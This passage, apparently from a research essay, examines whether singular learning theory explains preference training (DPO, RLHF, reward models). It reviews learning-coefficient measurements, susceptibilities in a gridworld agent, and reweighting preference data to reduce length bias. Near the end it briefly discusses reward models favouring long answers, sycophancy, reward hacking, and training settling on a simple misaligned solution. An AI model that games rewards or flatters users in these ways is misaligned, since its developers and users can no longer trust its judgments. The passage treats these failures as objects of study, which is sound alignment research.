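If the available policies are limited and their reward gaps form a curved set, the variance condition can fail. In a simple example from Watanabe, the data are points scattered around the origin of a plane, and the model is a bell-shaped distribution whose center must lie on a certain curve. Near the point closest to the origin, the curve stays almost the same distance from the origin. Moving the center a short distance a along the curve changes the predicted distribution by a KL divergence of about a²/2 but raises the loss by only a⁴/2. Random variation in the data then affects the posterior much more than the small rise in loss does. A policy family whose reward gaps formed an arc around the true gaps could behave the same way.

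In Watanabe's example, the difference in expected loss between a Bayesian prediction and the best setting shrinks like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of data points, rather than like 1/n. A thousand times as much data reduces the difference by a factor of 100 instead of the usual 1,000.

Part of the theory still applies. The volume of near-optimal weights can still follow a power law, so λ can exist even though it no longer determines the learning curve. Watanabe derives a relation between training loss and expected loss on new data, using the variance of each data point's log-probability across the posterior. This relation requires weaker conditions and holds in this example too. In principle, a developer with good posterior samples could use it to estimate how well a preference model will predict new labels, without knowing whether the model contains the true distribution. *Variational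 Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) notes that one can extend the rest of the theory to problems that aren't renormalizable, but with considerably more technical difficulty.

### Pairs collected during training

The standard theorems assume that developers choose all the pairs in advance or draw them from a fixed distribution. In online DPO, as Kim and colleagues describe it, developers train the policy on the current data in each round, make the result the new reference policy, and use it to generate pairs for the next round, so later pairs depend on earlier labels.

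Bayes' rule still holds under this dependence. The choice of the next pair depends only on data already collected, so it contributes the same factor for every w, and that factor cancels. The free energy formula, however, needs a new proof. The theorem of Elliott and colleagues for reinforcement learning allows trajectories from different distributions but assumes they are independent. A version for online preference data would need a central limit theorem for observations that depend on earlier ones, and probably also a collection policy that converges.

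The changing reference policy causes a separate problem. DPO measures the reward gap relative to the current reference, so the same gap corresponds to a different target policy in each round. If every round reached its optimum with the same β, the policy after three rounds would be proportional to π_ref · exp(3r/β), which is the optimum for a β one-third as large. Labels from different rounds therefore can't simply count towards the sample size n of a single posterior, unless the developer keeps the original reference policy throughout.

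Online collection can also supply missing information. In the earlier example, an alternative policy fitted every comparison between the vague and complete answers while giving the correct answer 93% of the time. If that policy generated the next pairs, about one in seven would compare the correct answer with one of the others. Those labels would rule out the alternative policy, and λ would rise from 1/2 to 1.

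### Analyses of DPO without singular learning theory

Most statistical work on DPO measures the difficulty of learning in other ways. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a bound for DPO with one term of order d/n^(3/2), where d is the number of policy parameters. Another term reflects how far the best available policy is from π* and doesn't shrink with more data. For a network with billions of parameters, the term proportional to d makes the bound of little use unless n is enormous.

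Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study gradient descent directly. They keep the network's features fixed and train only the last layer. They also assume that the prompts form clusters, with one pair of clusters for each concept, such as a personality trait. Under these assumptions, they show that after a limited amount of training the network ranks every training pair correctly with high probability, and they bound its error on new pairs. Unlike a theory of posteriors, their result describes a network partway through training.

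The closest counterpart to the free energy formula is the bound on the DPO policy's shortfall in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*. In full, it is a constant times

tr(I · Σ†) / n.

Here I is the policy's Fisher information matrix, and Σ measures how much the reward gaps of the compared pairs change when the weights change slightly. Σ† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ, which inverts Σ only in directions where it isn't zero, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The bound is large if some change in the weights affects the policy but hardly affects the gaps that labelers can see. A matching lower bound shows that, up to constants, no other method using the same labels does better on average.

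Suppose that, in the shop example at β = 1, some labelers compare the complete answer with the vague one and the rest compare it with the correct one.

| Share of comparisons that include the correct answer | tr(I · Σ†) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 199 | 1 |
| 0% | The bound doesn't apply | 1/2 |

The trace measures how much harm it does to neglect the correct answer, while λ stays the same until the last comparison is removed. The trace is therefore more useful for deciding which pairs to label. In the paper's experiments, choosing pairs to make the trace small improved DPO's results on movie reviews and on dialogues from Anthropic.

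However, the proof assumes that the network can represent π* and that the expected loss has a unique minimizer once directions that don't affect any comparison are removed. The paper acknowledges that a neural network's loss may have several minimizers.

A two-weight example shows what a singular analysis would add. Suppose the reward gap for a pair is ab and labelers are evenly split, so the true gap is zero. The best settings form the same cross as for a²b². At the crossing point, small changes in either weight have no first-order effect on the gap, so Σ and its pseudo-inverse are both zero there. The trace is therefore zero, as if there were nothing left to estimate. Singular learning theory accounts for all the best settings and gives λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2, so the posterior's expected error on the next label is about 1/(2n).

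For a large network, a singular analysis could replace the parameter count d with a λ that may be far smaller. It could also predict when the posterior will switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one as labels accumulate, which a bound around a single minimizer can't do. But its error rate would only measure how well the policy predicts labels. A guarantee about the policy itself would also require a bound on how far the policy can be from π* when its label predictions are nearly right. As the table shows, such a bound gets worse as comparisons involving some responses become rare.

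## Do measurements on trained networks support using the theory in post-training?

The free energy formula describes how a posterior over weights shifts as the number of data points n grows without limit. In post-training, the stage that includes DPO and RLHF, a developer instead takes a pretrained network, makes one fairly short gradient run and keeps the final weights. *Patterning in Practice*, the study that sampled the weights of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, trained that model in a single pass over about 75,000 preference pairs, in batches of 64, which took roughly 1,200 steps. The model had about 120,000 parameters for every pair.

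A network that gives every response the same reward has an average loss of log 2, or 0.69, and no network can have a loss below zero. Compared with that network, a perfect fit to 74,508 labels would lower the first term of the free energy by about 51,600. With n = 74,508, log n is 11.2, so by the formula's two leading terms, the posterior puts more weight on the perfect fit only if its learning coefficient is at most about 4,600 higher than the constant-reward network's. A regular model of this size would have a coefficient of 4.5 billion. Either the solutions near a pretrained network are extremely degenerate, or 75,000 pairs are too few for the formula to hold.

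### Where gradient descent and the posterior part ways

Gradient descent can settle on weights in a region to which the posterior gives little probability. In the two-weight model with excess loss a²b², the best settings are those where a or b is zero, which form a cross. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes a² − b² in this model, because the squares of both weights shrink at the same rate. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.5, it ends at a = 0.87 and b = 0. The posterior doesn't depend on the starting point. With a million data points and both weights limited to between −1 and 1, it puts about 96% of its probability on settings where neither weight exceeds 0.87 in size. The best settings of this small model all make the same predictions, but in a large network, settings that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on new prompts.

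Training on random batches adds noise to the weights, but near an ordinary minimum this noise does not spread them the way the posterior does. The posterior's variance in a direction with curvature h is 1/(nh), so it spreads further in flatter directions. If the model can represent the true distribution, stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size B has a variance of about η/(2B) in every direction, because the gradients in flatter directions are also less noisy. Reaching that spread takes about 1/(ηh) steps. With η and h both at 0.01, that is 10,000 steps, many more than the reward model was trained for.

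Batch noise also makes a direction effectively flat during training if the loss changes too little along it, even if more data would eventually determine the parameters in that direction. This could produce something like the theory's preference for large volumes in a network with no exact singularity. But the learning rate and batch size would then determine which directions count as flat, whereas in the theorems the sample size n does.

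### Do real networks have exact singularities?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob doubts that the theory describes large networks, even when the learning is Bayesian. Vaintrob accepts the theorems but objects to the conditions under which people use them. The theorems assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while n grows. In a network with very many parameters, the n needed to guarantee that the formula holds could, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the parameter count.

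The other objection is that the singularity has to be exact. Suppose the excess loss is a² + b²/10⁹. Both directions have some curvature, so λ is 1. But with n = 10⁶ data points and b restricted to [−1, 1], the posterior barely constrains b, and the model behaves as though λ were 1/2. The value 1 becomes accurate only when n is well above a billion. Vaintrob argues that, except for singularities that come from symmetries built into the architecture, almost any imperfection in a real network turns an exact singularity into an approximate one like this. The formula would then be correct in the limit but uninformative at any realistic n.

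One of the essay's examples is close to post-training. LoRA, which many developers use for preference training, represents a change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. How hard a target matrix is to represent depends on its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. The theory's distinctive prediction applies when some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob reports that most singular values in real weight matrices instead decline gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−0.3) or i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the 1,000th is 6.3% of the first and the next is only 0.04% smaller than the 1,000th, so there is no natural cutoff. According to the essay, rounding the small values down to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. This claim most needs checking, because the essay omits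 most of the calculation.

The other example is a network that learns to add numbers on a clock face. According to the essay, mean field theory predicts the network's free energy well. This theory describes large networks by treating each neuron's weights as a random draw from the same distribution. The leading coefficient comes from a numerical integral and isn't a rational number, whereas λ always is.

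Vaintrob concedes that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, and thinks highly of many experiments done in the name of singular learning theory. On this view, the experiments measure real properties of the loss near a trained network, similar to heat capacity in physics, and would remain useful even if singularities did not explain their results.

### What a billion-parameter language model shows

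Ji and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this dispute in a language model. They examined each of Pythia-1B's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward blocks) at all 154 saved pretraining checkpoints, on the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They had found a sampling problem with standard settings, so they kept only parameter changes that left the model's predictions almost unchanged.

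Inside that region the loss was very nearly quadratic. At one typical setting, the correction for everything beyond curvature was 0.03% of the estimate. In a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ · s/(1 + s), where s = (inverse temperature) × r² × h

and r is the typical size of the parameter changes. A steep direction contributes almost 1/2 and a flat one almost nothing. If the curvatures fell into two groups, large ones and zeros, the estimate would level off at λ as the inverse temperature rose. In Pythia-1B the curvatures have no such gap. At the highest inverse temperatures tested, a further hundredfold rise increased the estimate about fifteenfold.

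This is what we would expect from Vaintrob's argument. Such an experiment counts the directions that are steep at a chosen resolution, and a finer resolution gives a higher count. It is therefore hard to call any one of these counts the component's learning coefficient.

The geometry is related to what the components compute. Ji and colleagues switched off each component and measured how much the predictions changed. Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in that effect correlated with changes in the component's total curvature, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, though much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by LLC estimate matched their order of importance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16. According to the same paper, other researchers have applied these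 methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but those are base models, so these results concern pretraining.

### Two ways to bridge the gap

Researchers who apply the theory to trained networks respond in two ways to the mismatch between gradient training and Bayesian inference. One is to use the posterior only as a measuring tool. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the weights at some point in training and treats the region around them as a small Bayesian model. This doesn't require gradient descent to follow the posterior, so it can't predict which solution training will find.

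Local learning coefficient (LLC) estimation works best when the weights are near a minimum. Ji and colleagues give a formula for the estimate when they are not. With a loss of ½(u − 0.2)², a starting point of u = 0, and both the inverse temperature (n·t) and the pull towards the starting point set to 100, the estimated LLC is −1.25, while the true coefficient is 1/2. The estimate is negative because the samples drift downhill and have a lower average loss than the starting point. A policy halfway through post-training is likely to be away from a minimum too.

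The other reply is a hypothesis about training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters, but suggest that the solutions it favors at step k may resemble those the posterior favors for some n that increases with k. If so, training could produce a simple solution with a higher loss for a while before replacing it with a more accurate one. They worry that the simple solution might be misaligned.

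Measurements on trained networks offer suggestive evidence for using singular learning theory in post-training. Elliott and colleagues, whose gridworld agents moved from simple policies to complex ones, write that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but they call its link to gradient training a conjecture. Observing that a network learns in stages isn't enough to establish that link. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves mention, deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and the analysis of gradient descent explains this without any posterior.

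Some features of post-training can also be explained using only the gradient steps. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, works out how one small step on a sampled response changes the model's output in other contexts. The effect depends on how similar the network's internal representations of the two contexts are. They tend to be similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. So when a token is rewarded in one context, part of the update makes it more likely in many others. The policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, and rewarding them concentrates its output distribution further. This explains some loss of variety without using π* or a posterior over weights, but the analysis covers individual steps and doesn't predict where a long run will end.

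### Susceptibilities in a gridworld agent

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses the posterior to study agents by measuring susceptibilities. A susceptibility is how much the posterior average of some quantity changes when the training distribution changes slightly.

Suppose sampling near a reward model finds two kinds of network equally often, one that scores responses by length and one that scores them by content. The length-based network has a loss of 0.2 on a certain training pair and 1.2 on a benchmark where the wrong answers are longer. The content-based network has losses of 0.8 and 0.4. Giving the pair more weight makes the length-based network more probable, which raises the average benchmark loss. The size of the effect is minus the covariance of the two losses across the sampled networks, here 0.12. The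 full formula first subtracts each network's average training loss from its loss on the pair, but this changes nothing if both networks have the same average. With this formula, researchers can use samples they already have to predict the effect of changing the data, without retraining.

In the gridworld, where a mouse looks for cheese, the training distribution is the distribution of starting positions. The experiment measures how much regret rises when only one part of the network varies. A positive susceptibility means that training on a position more often would raise that part's learning coefficient, a measure of its complexity.

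In the first stage of training, the mouse moves up or left regardless of where the cheese is. Most positions from which this policy can't reach the cheese had susceptibilities near zero, but two sets did not. In one, the cheese is just below the top-left corner and the mouse starts in the top row. In the other, the cheese is one cell to the right of that corner and the mouse starts along the left wall. Elliott and colleagues guessed that these positions help the agent reach the final stage, in which it always goes to the cheese. To test this, they trained new agents without these positions, and a control group without the mirror-image positions near the bottom-right corner.

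| Positions removed | Runs | In final stage by checkpoint 5,000 | In final stage at the end | 95% interval at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% | 85.7–96.2% |
| Mirror-image positions | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% | 83.0–95.0% |
| The two flagged sets | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% | 58.0–76.0% |

This is good evidence that susceptibilities picked out positions that matter, but weaker evidence for the theory behind them. An ordinary account of exploration would also predict that the flagged positions are more useful. From those positions, a mouse that goes up and left ends up in the corner, one step from the cheese, and an occasional random move will reach it. From the control positions, the same mouse walks away from the cheese. A better control would remove other positions from which the mouse ends up close to the cheese, but which have low susceptibilities.

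In a second test, on agents that had reached the final stage, susceptibilities often separated one or two directions of travel from the rest, as if the network handled them with a simpler routine. Elliott and colleagues tried to push the agents off course by altering their internal activations. Among agents trained with the cheese always in a random cell, the separated directions were harder to disrupt in 76% of 79 runs, measured at the second fully connected layer. The training data could also determine which direction separated. When 30% of episodes placed the mouse directly to the right of the cheese and the rest were random, this direction alone separated in 77% of 100 runs, compared with about 15% of runs without the change.

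Several results didn't fit. In a population where half the episodes had the cheese in the corner, two directions resisted disruption even in the 63 runs where susceptibilities hadn't identified them. Runs that skipped the middle stage, in which the mouse always heads for the corner, showed a larger difference in resistance than runs that passed through it (0.19 against 0.11 at the start of the final stage). This counts against Elliott and colleagues' suspicion that the simpler routine was left over from that stage. By the end of training with cheese placed at random, the separation had vanished from the susceptibilities in 95 of 97 runs, but the difference in resistance remained.

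The paper acknowledges that policy-gradient training isn't Bayesian inference, and that its results add empirical evidence without closing the gap between the two. The theorem behind the method also excludes most random environments. The paper doesn't systematically check how much the clusters depend on the sampler's settings. It also reports an informal attempt to choose starting positions that would reshape the final stage in a planned way, but the results weren't clear enough to pursue.

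### From the gridworld to RLHF

Elliott and colleagues propose the same analysis for RLHF. Prompts would replace starting positions, and researchers could perturb either how often each prompt occurs or the reward for its responses. They suggest starting with the reward model, to see which features of the preference data its training treats as a single feature.

That order makes sense because measuring a reward model takes less compute than measuring a policy. Computing a reward model's loss on a preference pair requires only a forward pass. Even so, computing the susceptibilities in *Patterning in Practice* took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, for 400 sampled networks and 74,508 pairs. For a policy, the relevant quantity is its regret, and estimating that requires generating responses from every sampled network.

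Reusing old responses with importance weights saves little if the responses are long. If a nearby network makes each token 1.01 times as likely, it makes a 1,000-token response about 21,000 times as likely, and a few responses can then dominate the average. Elliott and colleagues think the approach will need a substitute for regret that takes less compute, such as a learned prediction of the reward. As it stands, the January theorem also doesn't cover KL-penalized training.

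### Do small datasets explain the taste for long answers?

Reward models tend to overrate long and heavily formatted responses. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this may result from the trade-off between fit and complexity. Preference datasets are small compared with pretraining data, and with few data points the posterior can put more weight on a simple rule than on a complex one that fits better. They think the same trade-off may explain sycophancy and reward hacking. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which a simple misaligned solution gets more posterior weight than a complex aligned one when there are few data points.

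The number of preference pairs, n, should be compared with the differences in loss and in learning coefficient, not with the size of the pretraining data. Suppose that a length-based rule correctly gives each label a 60% chance, while a content-based rule correctly gives each a 75% chance. Their average losses are 0.673 and 0.562. Over 74,508 pairs the difference adds up to about 8,250, so the posterior puts more weight on the length-based solution only if the learning coefficient of the content-based solution is more than about 735 higher. That is possible in a network with billions of parameters, but nobody has measured it.

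A simpler explanation is that length does predict the labels. *Patterning in Practice* cites an earlier finding that the longer response is preferred in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets. A network that can't predict preferences perfectly from content should therefore use length too, however many pairs it is trained on. The paper also cites a proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simple model, preference training learns misleading features even from unlimited data. A third possibility is that gradient descent learns length first because it is easy to learn, and developers stop training before the network learns enough about content.

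| Explanation | More pairs from the same source, same number of steps | More passes over the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior favors a simpler solution | Bias falls, perhaps suddenly, and the LLC rises | Little change |
| Length predicts the labels | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Gradient descent learns length first | Little change | Bias falls |

The first row assumes that n is the number of distinct pairs. If training steps stand in for n, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize, more passes over the same pairs would also reduce the bias, and only the LLC could distinguish the first explanation from the third. Even then, the LLC estimate would have to be lower for the biased network over a wide range of temperatures, because an estimate at a single temperature reflects only one resolution.

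The existing evidence is inconclusive. In the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on an early Skywork dataset got 49.3% of these pairs right. Later versions, trained on tens of millions of pairs, reached 86.5% and 93.5%. But the developers had also selected the new pairs more carefully, so the improvement may have come from quality rather than quantity. With the newer data, accuracy on Hard pairs also rose with network size, from 54.8% for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% for one with 8 billion. So bias in the data doesn't fully explain the errors, though the larger network may simply be better at judging content.

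*Patterning in Practice* kept the number of pairs fixed and changed their weights. It calculated the susceptibility of three losses to each training pair: those on RM-Bench's Easy pairs (where the right answer has the more elaborate style), Normal pairs (where the styles match) and Hard pairs. It then solved for the weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained with them. Wang and Murfet had introduced this method, patterning, on small models. *Patterning in Practice* also tested a version with separate goals for each of five subject areas.

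| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three goals | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen goals | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three goals, the reward model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content, since accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly. In chat, accuracy ended up near 66% on both Easy and Hard pairs, while in code nothing changed. Reweighting by length alone overshot, leaving accuracy higher on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and it lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, far more. So the susceptibilities contain information beyond response length.

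They also helped to trace a failure. With three goals, the reward model became much worse at preferring the helpful answer when a question was alarming but harmless, and its accuracy on the Easy pairs of this kind fell by 44 points. The method had reduced the weight of 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. Restoring their normal weight removed about two-thirds of the damage.

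The results show that the bias depends on the mix of pairs, which is consistent with all three explanations. They don't test the free energy formula, because the identity that turns a susceptibility into a covariance holds for any posterior, singular or not, and doesn't involve λ. The sampler's settings suggest that the loss landscape may have had only a small effect. The loss had a weight of 300 and the pull towards the trained weights had a strength of 50,000, so the pull was stronger in any direction with curvature below about 167. Where the pull dominates, a susceptibility is, to first order, the similarity between two gradients at the trained weights. Comparing patterning with a reweighting based on plain gradient similarity would show how much the posterior adds.

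The paper cautions that the weights changed too much for the linear approximation behind the method to hold, so the method's success at this strength is an empirical finding. It also cautions that RM-Bench supplied both the goals and the main test, and that RewardBench 2 influenced the choice of settings.

### The missing measurement

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published LLC measurements across a DPO or RLHF run. Estan Ruiz's 2026 project proposal, *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, describes a similar experiment. Researchers would fine-tune base models with different safety methods, track the LLC during training, and check whether its trajectory is related to how easily users can jailbreak the resulting models.

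Studies of curvature can't fill this gap, because curvature can change while the learning coefficient stays the same. A loss of ½s²(w − 1)² has a learning coefficient of 1/2 whether s is 0.01 or 100, although its curvature differs by a factor of 100 million. In the gridworld, the LLC estimate fell steadily during the final stage, but its average rank correlation with total curvature was only 0.49. Logits-SAM, a curvature-based method for DPO from ICLR 2026, is therefore not evidence about the LLC.

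DPO would be the natural place to begin, because computing its loss requires no new responses and the reference policy's log-probabilities have to be computed only once. But training starts at the reference policy, where the gradient of the DPO loss is clearly nonzero, so the reference policy isn't a minimum of that loss. It therefore has no local learning coefficient for the DPO loss, and the estimator could return a negative number.

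Ji and colleagues avoided this problem in Pythia-1B by measuring how far nearby networks' predictions diverge from the checkpoint's, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. For DPO, the equivalent would be the divergence between label probabilities. Adding the second estimate, over whole responses, at each checkpoint would show whether the labels leave more of the policy undetermined as training goes on. Both estimates would need to be made at several temperatures, and a control run with shuffled labels would be needed to separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of moving the weights at all.
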